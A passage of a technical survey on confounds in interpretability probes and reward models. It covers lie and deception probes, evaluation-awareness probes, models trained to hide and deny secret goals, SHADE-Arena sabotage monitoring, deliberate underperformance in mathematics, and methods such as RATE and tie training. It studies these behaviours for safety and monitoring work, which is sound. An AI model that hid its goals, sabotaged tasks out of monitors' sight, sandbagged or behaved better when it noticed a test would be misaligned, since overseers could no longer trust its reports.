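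With plain statements, all three probes caught far fewer misleading answers than lies. Adding the question narrowed the gap, and Berger suggests that training on dialogue helps because it makes false statements easier to recognise as deceptive. But many of the misleading answers also fail to answer the question, so a probe could flag the one about predators simply because it isn't about hippopotamuses. The last row supports this suspicion, since a probe for falsehood should not flag misleading answers more often than lies. Testing the probes on irrelevant but harmless answers would show whether they detect evasion or deception.

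*AgentDecept* (2026) covers a wider range of deception by AI agents, with separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. Its falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on records of a Gemini agent. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the records containing falsification, and at 1% it detected only 18.9%. Even a 2% rate may be too high for long tasks, because a harmless record with 50 turns would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent.

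The activations in this test came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the Gemini agent's records. The probe could therefore detect only what GLM represented about the text, not Gemini's intentions. It may still be a useful monitor, but its success is not evidence that a deceptive model's own activations reveal its intentions.

### Evaluation awareness and the look of a benchmark

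Researchers study evaluation awareness because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards. They usually train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from real user requests. Benchmark questions have a recognisable format, often with lettered options, so the probe may learn to detect only this format.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two features independently. A standard probe was trained on benchmark questions and user requests matched for length. A paired probe was also trained on user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and on conversational text from a dialogue test. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

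| Prompts | Standard probe (%) | Paired probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational text from a dialogue test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe evidently learned the format of the requests rather than their tone, since rewriting them in formal, academic language without changing their structure had almost no effect.

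It's less clear that the paired probe learned evaluation awareness. All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and none of the evaluation prompts did. The probe could therefore have learned the source of the text, much as the lie detector in the model-identity study learned the author. The conversational prompts are also just the first turns of dialogues, with no obvious sign that they belong to a test, so a model might be unable to recognise them as test prompts. Neither probe classified any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as an evaluation. The study covers only linear probes on one 8-billion-parameter model, and Devbunova doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

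Even the wording used to define an evaluation can change the conclusion. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to present the same task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then computed a difference-of-means direction for each of the 36 combinations. Each model's score was the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer, which earlier studies had used to test whether larger models are more aware of evaluation.

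Noël applied this to four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With one choice of wording, the score rose with model size (correlation +0.94). Changing only the description of ordinary use changed the correlation to −0.02 or −0.82. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Each correlation is based on only four models, but the trends were mostly reproducible when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the test items. Two published studies disagree about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both results lie within the range Noël got by changing the wording.

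Directions from different examples with the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. Braun and colleagues found something similar for steering vectors from different prompt formats. A researcher who checked only whether a direction was stable across examples would therefore be much too confident in it.

In Noël's analysis, the choice of model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. The figure might be higher with models that differed more in size or design. But much of the remaining variance arose because the models' ranking changed with the wording. Adding test items can't fix this, but averaging over many wordings helps. The test set is also confounded, because its evaluation items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and its deployment items are real user requests. Even directions that carried no information about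 evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable evidence for probes in *Telling FIBS*. They tried to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, but not misleading statements that are true. They trained the probes mainly on *contextual falsehoods*, where the transcript shows that the statement is false, for instance because a tool has just returned a different result. They then tested the probes on *introspective falsehoods*, where someone reading the transcript can't tell that the statement is false.

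The FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. Many include a follow-up question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the probe has to judge the reply.

| Earlier answer | Reply | The reply is |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | True |
| True | No | False |
| False | Yes | False |
| False | No | True |

If the four cases are equally common, neither the earlier answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label. The team also balanced the classes, controlled for length and number of messages, and mixed a model's own answers with answers from elsewhere.

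The four types of probe tested ranged from linear ones to small transformers that read many layers and tokens. In SHADE-Arena, where an agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another, the strongest probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false-positive rate on Qwen3.5-397B, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the later steps in sabotaged tasks than a monitor based on Kimi K3, an open model. The negative examples included steps from the same tasks before the agent began its secret work, so the hidden instruction alone doesn't explain these results. The comparison is less fair to some commercial models, which did worse as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The text monitors' high scores show that most of this sabotage was visible in the transcripts.

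The hidden-goal tests are more revealing. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to have a secret goal and deny it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, so the same denial could be a lie from one model and the truth from another. Five of the eight AUROCs were between 90.4% and 99.7%, and the other three were 83%, 81% and 63%. The team kept only lies that a monitor with access to the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that the monitor had not flagged, so the tests exclude some of the harder cases.

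Asking the model directly worked about as well as using a probe. After the model's denial, the researchers asked whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. This simpler method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for a transformer probe. The result is encouraging for monitoring, but it doesn't show that the probes detect anything a direct question couldn't reveal.

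One model was supposed to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers but not to free users. When it denied this goal to business customers, a probe caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. When it gave free users the same denial, the probe flagged 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that doesn't believe it has the goal. They give a similar explanation for the model that scored 63%, which was trained to underperform in mathematics, and support it with other experiments. When the conversation included an example of that model's own behaviour, the AUROC rose to 93%. These explanations are plausible, but without an independent measure of belief it is hard to tell whether the probe missed a lie or the model wasn't lying.

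The other two introspective tests leave more room for confounds. In one, the team found multiple-choice questions that a model always answered the same way, then added a hint that could pull it to another answer. The larger models' probes almost perfectly detected when a model had abandoned its own answer. But if the hint always pointed to a different answer, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the answer matched the hint. In the other test, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, and all four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 98% except on the smallest model. The team left out answers that its judge was unsure about, and the false answers often repeated the government's position, which may have a recognisable style.

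### What the successful probes did differently

The clearest improvements came from data in which the confound no longer predicted the label. Jayabahu added rival trials, von Klinski and colleagues added instructions to answer wrongly, and Devbunova added user requests in benchmark format. The follow-up questions in FIBS do something similar. But other confounds can remain. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt could not rely on differences between prompts, yet it failed the compliance test.

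Asking the model a direct question also seems to help, but it isn't enough. The "Did you lie?" probe in the character tests used a direct question and still scored 0.328 when true and false answers shared a prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask a question too, but they also take the difference between the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No", which cancels out anything in the conversation that shifts both scores equally.

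The FIBS probes also had much more training data and, in some cases, a more complex design. On the largest models, performance in SHADE-Arena kept improving as the training data grew to the full dataset, even with the mix of sources held constant, so the amount of data matters. But the small linear probe of von Klinski and colleagues did well on the character tests when trained only on elementary facts, so large datasets aren't always necessary. The two teams used different tests. Running the FIBS probes on the compliance test would be an easy way to learn whether scale and variety remove that confound too.

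Most of these remedies need labelled examples in which the model says something false. Jayabahu points out that a developer who hasn't yet caught a model deceiving anyone may have none. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer some hope, because their probes were trained mostly on artificial lies by other models and still detected many lies about hidden goals. However, those goals were deliberately trained into the models, and the researchers already knew the goals when they asked about them.

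## Tests that reveal a confound

A high AUROC on held-out data doesn't show whether a direction tracks the intended property or something correlated with it. In an invented example, a team computes a difference-of-means direction from 500 helpful and 500 unhelpful answers and calls it "helpfulness". Bullet points appear in 80% of the helpful answers and 20% of the unhelpful ones. The direction gives an answer 1 point for bullet points, half a point for polished wording, and nothing for helpfulness. None of the 1,000 answers has polished wording.

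If the team pairs every helpful answer with every unhelpful one, the helpful answer alone has bullet points in 64% of pairs, the unhelpful one alone has them in 4%, and the scores tie in the other 32%. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80, and new answers of the same kind will give the same value.

A team that already suspects bullet points can start by looking at those groups of pairs separately. The direction ranks every pair in the first group correctly and every pair in the second wrongly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) splits the pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, in the same way for features such as length and exclamation marks. The split needs no new texts, but answers with bullet points may also be longer or better organised, so the split can't show which of these features the score depends on.

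### Rewriting the suspected feature

Counterfactual rewriting is meant to change only the suspected feature in an answer. A language model usually does the rewriting and makes other changes too, such as correcting typos, so Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewrites with each other.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, worked out when such a comparison gives the right answer. Their procedure has four steps:

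1. Ask a language model to remove the feature from an answer that has it, or add it to one that doesn't, and to change nothing else.
2. Ask it to reverse that change in the rewritten answer.
3. Take the score of the rewrite with the feature minus the score of the rewrite without it, ignoring the original.
4. Average the differences over all the answers.

In the bullet-point example, both rewrites come out polished, so each gains half a point.

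| Original answer | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from original and first rewrite | Effect from the two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With bullet points | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Without bullet points | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The two rewrites give the correct effect of 1.0 in both rows. The errors from using a single rewrite would cancel on average in this dataset, because half the answers have bullet points. If 80% had them, the single-rewrite estimate would be 0.7.

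The general argument assumes that the reward is a sum, g(w, z) + h(ξ). Here w is the target feature, z is everything that the rewriter leaves alone, and ξ is everything that it may change by accident. Comparing an original that has the feature with its rewrite gives

g(1, z) − g(0, z) + h(ξ_original) − h(ξ_rewrite)

and the last two terms are an error. With two rewrites, both values of ξ come from the rewriter. If its accidental changes have the same distribution whether it is adding or removing the feature, their average effects cancel. RATE therefore fails if accidental changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, or if their effect on the reward depends on whether the feature is present.

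Reber and colleagues tested RATE in a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the initial vowel affected a reward model's scores. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected its typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives the initial vowel an effect of −2.0 on this review, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 0. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the share of misspelled words grew, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

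On several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That may be true of the reward models they tested, but it doesn't explain why the accuracy of Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT reward model fell almost to chance when they balanced its training data for length. The method's assumptions are also doubtful for length, because rewriters tend to add facts when they lengthen an answer and drop some when they shorten it.

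The average effect can also hide differences between answers. For example, removing bullet points from a recipe may matter more than adding them to a condolence letter. Reber and colleagues therefore also report the effect separately for answers that originally had the feature and answers that didn't. The two effects can differ substantially.

A near-zero effect is good evidence that a score relies little on a feature, at least on average across the tested texts. But a team can judge the quality of the rewrites only by reading them, and some features, such as the style of a particular model, are hard to describe in an instruction. The team should also rewrite answers to be more or less helpful while keeping their format. In the example, the score wouldn't change, which is a more serious problem for a "helpfulness" direction than its reliance on bullet points.

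### Adjusting for measured features

Rewriting is impractical when the scores come from people, because each rewritten answer would need new votes. Analysts can instead use regression to estimate a feature's effect from existing data. In the example, regressing the direction's score on helpfulness and bullet points gives a coefficient of 0 for helpfulness and 1 for bullet points. The regression can separate the two effects because the data include 100 helpful answers without bullet points and 100 unhelpful ones with them. If the team records word counts but not bullet points, and word counts are unrelated to bullet points, the coefficient for helpfulness will be 0.6, the difference in how often helpful and unhelpful answers have bullet points.

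The best-known application is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four style features to the Bradley-Terry model behind the rankings: length and the numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold elements. For chatbots A and B, the adjusted model is

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

Here β_A and β_B are the chatbots' strengths, z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ contains a coefficient for each style feature. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1020 ≈ 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60 ≈ 0.33. It then normalises the results.

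Because the regression gives each chatbot its own strength, it can't learn the length effect γ just from better chatbots writing more. It has to use variation between answers, such as a chatbot writing more than it usually does, and inherited scores don't allow this comparison.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
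| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the regression included all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. If a chatbot kept its position, these four features could not explain that position, at least in the form the regression used.

The table also shows how omitting one feature can distort the coefficient of another. The coefficient for lists is 0.111 without length and 0.031 with it, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from length or something correlated with length. The coefficient for length could shrink in the same way if LMSYS measured another feature. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. If voters value the reasoning, the regression attributes some of its effect to length, and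 chatbots that explain their reasoning well get lower scores than they should.

An unmeasured feature unrelated to the measured ones causes the opposite error, because its effect remains in the chatbot's estimated strength. A cheerful chatbot, for example, would keep the credit for any votes it won by being cheerful. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji counts and sentiment to the regression, which addresses that case. But Arena, the leaderboard's current operator, acknowledges that the extended analysis is still observational and that positive sentiment may correlate with quality.

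### What a probe could have learned instead

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

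| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate, but the large network could have done nearly as well on arbitrary tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of whether ELMo represents grammar. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

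*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks may be too unlike real language to be a useful comparison, because the best model for one is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that would have counted as the least selective because it scored 74.48% on a control task, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, and reports that this needs less tuning.

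Comparison with random labels would not expose the bullet-point direction. A direction fitted to random labels for individual answers would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on new answers, far below the bullet-point direction's 0.80, because random labels have no pattern that generalises. The bullet-point direction passes the test because bullet points are a real pattern in the activations. High selectivity is evidence against memorisation, but a probe that has learned a confound can also be highly selective.

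Simple baselines are more useful for detecting a confound. The team trains a classifier on only the length, format or source of each text and compares its performance with the probe's. In the example, a rule that only checks for bullet points has an AUROC of 0.80, the same as the direction. A strong baseline shows that a probe could rely on that feature, but not that this one does. To test that, the team has to vary the feature separately, as Devbunova did by putting user requests into benchmark format. If the baseline is at chance, that feature alone can't explain the probe's success. If the probe beats a strong baseline, the extra accuracy must come from something else, which could be another confound.

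A random split won't expose the source as a confound, as with the lie detectors that recognised the author. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on a control task only for words it saw in training. The same reasoning applies to whole texts. If a team gives each of ten chatbots a random label and a probe predicts those labels for new answers, the probe must be recognising the chatbots. On chatbots that weren't in the training data, it would perform at chance on average.

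The remedy is to hold out whole groups, such as every answer from one chatbot, every question from one dataset or every text built from one template. If a probe keeps its accuracy on each held-out group, its success doesn't depend on recognising the groups in its training data. A drop is harder to interpret, since the held-out group may be more difficult. Holding out groups also misses any confound that all the groups share. If every chatbot puts bullet points in its better answers, the direction in the example will score 0.80 on each chatbot's answers.

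### Confounds that nobody has named

All of these checks except holding out groups start from a feature that someone suspects. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for suspects:

1. A language model receives batches of unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for more than three bullet points.
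2. The program runs every pattern on the dataset and keeps those that are significantly associated with a label, provided that the association also appears in a separate part of the data.
3. It checks whether the trained model predicts that label too often on examples that have the pattern but a different correct label.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label hasn't changed. If the trained model's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the pattern counts as one that the model exploits.

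The last two steps matter because a model may not use a pattern in its training data. On MNLI, the dataset of premises and statements, the first two steps selected ten patterns. The final test confirmed nine of them for BERT, an older language model, and six for its successor RoBERTa. Neither model appeared to use the pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.01), which was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the second statement. That result is weak, however, because only 27 edited examples were available, which gave the test little power to detect a small effect.

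For film reviews, the program selected words such as "terrible" and "excellent", but none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test passed the final step. Each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so the test measured whether a word mattered beyond the opinion it helped to express, and apparently none did. A purely statistical search would have reported these words as confounds, even though they are part of what the classifier should detect.

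The final step compares an original with a single rewrite, so it has the problem that RATE was designed to solve. It often removes several patterns at once, and Ravuru and Srivastava note that the measured effect is then an upper bound on the effect of each pattern. A human reviewer found that 94 of the 100 edits they checked kept the correct label, but this doesn't rule out changes in tone or fluency.

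Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers for testing reward models. An odds ratio of 6 in the table means the odds of the stated outcome are six times as high for answers with the pattern as for those without it.

| Subset | Pattern | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
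| Safety | Refusal phrase, after a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |

This analysis did not include a reward model, so the patterns describe only the benchmark's labels. In Focus, 81% of answers with more than three bullet points were rejected ones. Combined with the odds ratio, this implies that about 41% of answers with three or fewer were rejected. A reward model that penalized bullet points would therefore do well on Focus without evaluating the content.

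Some of the patterns may not be confounds. The Safety labels are presumably meant to reward refusing to reveal personal information, and an odds ratio can't separate the refusal from the phrase used to express it. The phrase in Math may be typical of one model that wrote many of the correct solutions. None of the 95 candidates was significant in another subset, on following precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the subset may have no surface patterns, or their code may have been unable to express them.

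### Letting the data propose the features

Topic and tone are difficult to write as a line of code. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Hiramatsu and colleagues used to break up steering vectors. Here it has 32 learned vectors d, and it approximates an input e by adding them up with weights z:

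e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

The input is the difference between the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt. On average, only about four learned features have non-zero weights for each pair. A language model then describes what distinguishes the answers in five pairs with high values of a feature. Another model labels 300 held-out pairs using only that description, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature if the labels correlate significantly with the feature's values.

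These steps show which features vary between the answers in a dataset without using the votes, so a team could find missing combinations before paying for votes. A feature that never varies can't influence what a reward model learns about voters' preferences. But if two features always vary together, training doesn't push the autoencoder to give them separate vectors, so a description that mentions only one of them can hide the aliasing.

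Movva and colleagues use a logistic regression to find out what voters prefer, predicting votes from each feature while controlling for length. In votes from Chatbot Arena, Markdown formatting raised an answer's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, another preference dataset, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. A reward model that learned this preference would tend to rank answers in RewardBench2's Focus subset in the wrong order. Another easy test is to try a score on datasets where the suspected feature has opposite associations.

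In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on the votes might still penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

Movva and colleagues state that the features may not have caused the votes, but they show by experiment that one feature affects what a reward model learns. Arena voters tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of unsafe answers. When the team reversed the 1,000 votes where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model, its accuracy on RewardBench2's safety subset rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%. Reversing votes also teaches the opposite preference, so the gain may be larger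 than the damage done by the original votes.

The named features achieved about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance in predicting human votes, so the reward model was using information that the descriptions didn't capture. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from a reward model's scores instead. From 50 scored pairs, it proposed six possible biases that survived a counterfactual check, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

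In the invented example, either kind of search could find the bullet points. The odds that a response is labeled helpful are 4 to 1 with bullet points and 1 to 4 without, an odds ratio of 16. RATE could then confirm that the direction responds to bullet points.

### Features and texts outside the test

Each of these tests can reveal confounds only in the features and texts it includes. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests reward models for biases towards length and Markdown, but its appendix mentions a reward model that strongly preferred coding answers with no explanation, a bias the benchmark doesn't test for. The choice of texts can limit a test just as much, as it did in Cross-Rule Transfer, where every question had the same correct answer.

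The direction in the example also rewards polished wording. No regression, baseline or held-out group can detect this in the original answers, because none of them is polished. RATE cancels the effect by design. Answers rewritten twice are back in their original format but score half a point more than the originals, which is the only sign of the effect. Reber and colleagues use such shifts as evidence that a rewriter has changed something besides the target feature.

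If a team removed the direction's reliance on bullet points and then used the direction as a reward, the policy could still gain half a point per answer by polishing its wording. Its answers would soon differ from the 1,000 that the team had tested. A theorem about audit distributions, discussed below, concerns this difference between the tested answers and the policy's later ones.

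## Training methods that reduce reliance on a confound

A team that finds a confound in its reward model can add training pairs, edit the activations that the score depends on, or change how much each existing pair counts. Suppressing length uniformly lowered reward models' accuracy on WebGPT by three to four points, so newer methods are designed to reduce the weight on a confound without also reducing the weight on quality.

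### Where a confound's weight comes from

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) derived the weight that a confound receives in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on comparisons, with β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as an implicit reward. They assumed that this reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, some of which are causal, meaning that they determine quality, while the rest are spurious. Training is then a logistic regression on the feature differences between preferred and rejected responses, as it is for a linear reward model.

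Take one feature of each kind, quality and length. For each pair, let q be the winner's quality minus the loser's, and let ℓ be the same difference in length. If differences in reward are small and β = 1, the weight on length settles at

w_ℓ = 2 · (E[q²]·E[ℓ] − E[qℓ]·E[q]) / (E[q²]·E[ℓ²] − E[qℓ]²)

The first term of the numerator, *mean bias*, is present when winners are longer than losers on average. The second, *correlation leakage*, is present when differences in length correlate with differences in quality. More data from the same source doesn't change any of these averages, so it doesn't change the weight.

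For an example, let E[q²] = E[ℓ²] = 1, E[qℓ] = 0.5 and E[q] = 0.2.

| Average extra length of winners, E[ℓ] | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |

Longer answers tend to be better in these data, so when preferred answers are not longer on average than rejected ones, the regression gives length a negative weight. This may be why two of the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on length-balanced data had slightly negative correlations with length.

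When E[ℓ] is 0.10, the two terms cancel. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on a confound is "generically" nonzero, which allows for such exceptions, but this one is important because the terms always cancel if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and judge only quality, however closely length and quality are correlated. Length gets weight only if it predicts votes in a way that the measured quality doesn't, for instance because raters like long answers or the model's quality feature is noisy.

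### Ties with random labels

Moya and colleagues propose *tie training*. A team collects pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in other features, picks a winner for each pair at random, and mixes these ties with the ordinary comparisons. The loss function stays the same.

A single gradient step shows how this works. Suppose the reward is r = q + 0.8ℓ, where q and ℓ are now the quality and length of one response. Two responses have the same quality, but one is longer by 2. Its reward is therefore higher by 1.6, and the model predicts that it is preferred with probability σ(1.6) = 0.832. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on length changes as follows.

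| Random label | Pull on the length weight | New length weight |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins | 2 × (1 − 0.832) = +0.336 | 0.834 |
| Shorter response wins | −2 × 0.832 = −1.664 | 0.634 |
| Average of the two | −0.664 | 0.734 |

The label that contradicts the model's prediction has the larger effect, so the length weight falls on average. The quality weight stays at 1 because the responses don't differ in quality. The steps get smaller as the length weight approaches zero, where the effects of the two labels cancel.

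An ordinary pair can instead raise the length weight. For example, a winner that is better by 1 and longer by 2 already scores 2.6 higher, and the same learning rate raises the weight by 0.014. One tie therefore offsets about five such pairs.

Ties increase E[ℓ²] relative to the other averages in the formula for w_ℓ. If a quarter of the training pairs are ties with an average squared length difference of 3, the weight on length in the first row of the earlier table falls from 0.16 to 0.07, and the weight on quality rises from 0.32 to 0.37. Moya and colleagues prove, under a further regularity condition, that ties shrink reliance on confounds. With several confounds, however, the proof limits only a combined measure of their weights, so the weight on any one confound could still grow.

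They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details such as lobby size and building age had a 0.99 correlation with value in training. The table gives accuracy when the test kept, removed or reversed that correlation.

| Training data | Same (%) | Absent (%) | Reversed (%) |
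|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With 30% ties, small differences in irrelevant details | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With 30% ties, large differences in irrelevant details | 92 | 83 | 87 |

The two runs with ties had more training data than the rest but the same amount as each other, so quantity can't explain the difference between them. A model that ignored the irrelevant details should do equally well on all three tests if they are equally hard. The uneven scores in the last row therefore suggest that the tests differ in difficulty or that the model still relies on those details somewhat, perhaps in the opposite direction. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. It reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

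Tie training requires someone to judge which responses are equally good, but not to name the confound, because random labels weaken the link between winning and any feature that differs within the ties. If the judge actually scores responses by q + 0.5ℓ, where q is quality and ℓ is length, the judge will call two responses tied when one is longer by 2 and worse by 1. Training on such ties drives the length weight towards half the quality weight, which reproduces the judge's bias. The discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the method, reaches a similar conclusion. Carefully chosen ties can reduce reliance on features that would fool a hasty judge, but they can't correct the careful judge's own mistakes.

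### Choosing which ties to use

Ties are not equally useful. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that the gradient from a tie, averaged over both labels, is

(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d

where d is the difference in spurious features and m is the difference in implicit reward. If the model already gives both responses the same reward, m is zero and the tie has no effect.

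Training on a tie can also increase reliance on confounds. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.2 per emoji. One response in a tie is one unit longer than the other but has three fewer emojis, so its reward is 0.4 higher. Training on the tie lowers the weight on length and raises the weight on emojis by three times as much. If emoji counts vary much more than length in the data, overall reliance on the two confounds goes up.

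*Selective Tie Learning* compares two ways of ranking ties. The first estimates each tie's *influence*, which is how much adding it would reduce overall reliance after all the weights readjust. In a linear model with known features, the estimate had the right sign for 99.8% of ties. For neural networks, the paper approximates influence using gradients, the curvature of the loss and a separate set of ties for measuring reliance. The second method picks the ties with the largest absolute m, which requires only running the model on each response. If the ties' spurious differences follow a normal distribution that matches the training data, this is the best ranking on average among those that use only m.

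The team compared selections of 500 ties on a similar hotel task and on a safety dataset with added emojis. In the safety dataset, the safe response was always the preferred one, and it usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test. The table shows accuracy when the correlations are reversed.

| How the 500 ties were chosen | Hotels (%) | Emojis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.6 | 59.3 |
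| Largest difference in implicit reward | 92.1 | 68.4 |

Training on 300 selected ties for hotels, or 500 for emojis, worked better than training on 750 random ones. On hotels, the ranking that takes less compute did about as well as ranking by estimated influence, and on emojis it did better.

These experiments made the ties by editing known confounds (replacing the irrelevant hotel details or deleting the emojis), so quality barely changed. Rewriting ordinary text is less reliable because a rewrite may accidentally damage an answer. A good reward model will then give the two versions very different scores, and selecting the pairs with the largest score differences will favour these faulty ties. The team leaves the problem of building reliable ties to future work.

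### Pairs that differ in quality

Ties can't show a model what quality is. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine ties with pairs that differ in a named aspect of quality. Their method is called Crome, and it has four steps:

1. A language model lists the causal attributes of a good answer to the question, such as factuality and relevance. This list is the *causal rubric*.
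2. The language model rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the winner of a new pair.
3. The program attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, since neither answer is relevant.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

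The third step deals with confounds that change along with quality. A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so training on the pair from the second step rewards both clarity and length. The third step places the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The extra clarity is worthless there but the extra length remains, so training on the tie discourages rewarding length. This works if length affects the model's reward equally for every question. A reward model could instead learn to ignore length only when both answers are off topic, which would fit the ties and leave the bias in place for ordinary questions.

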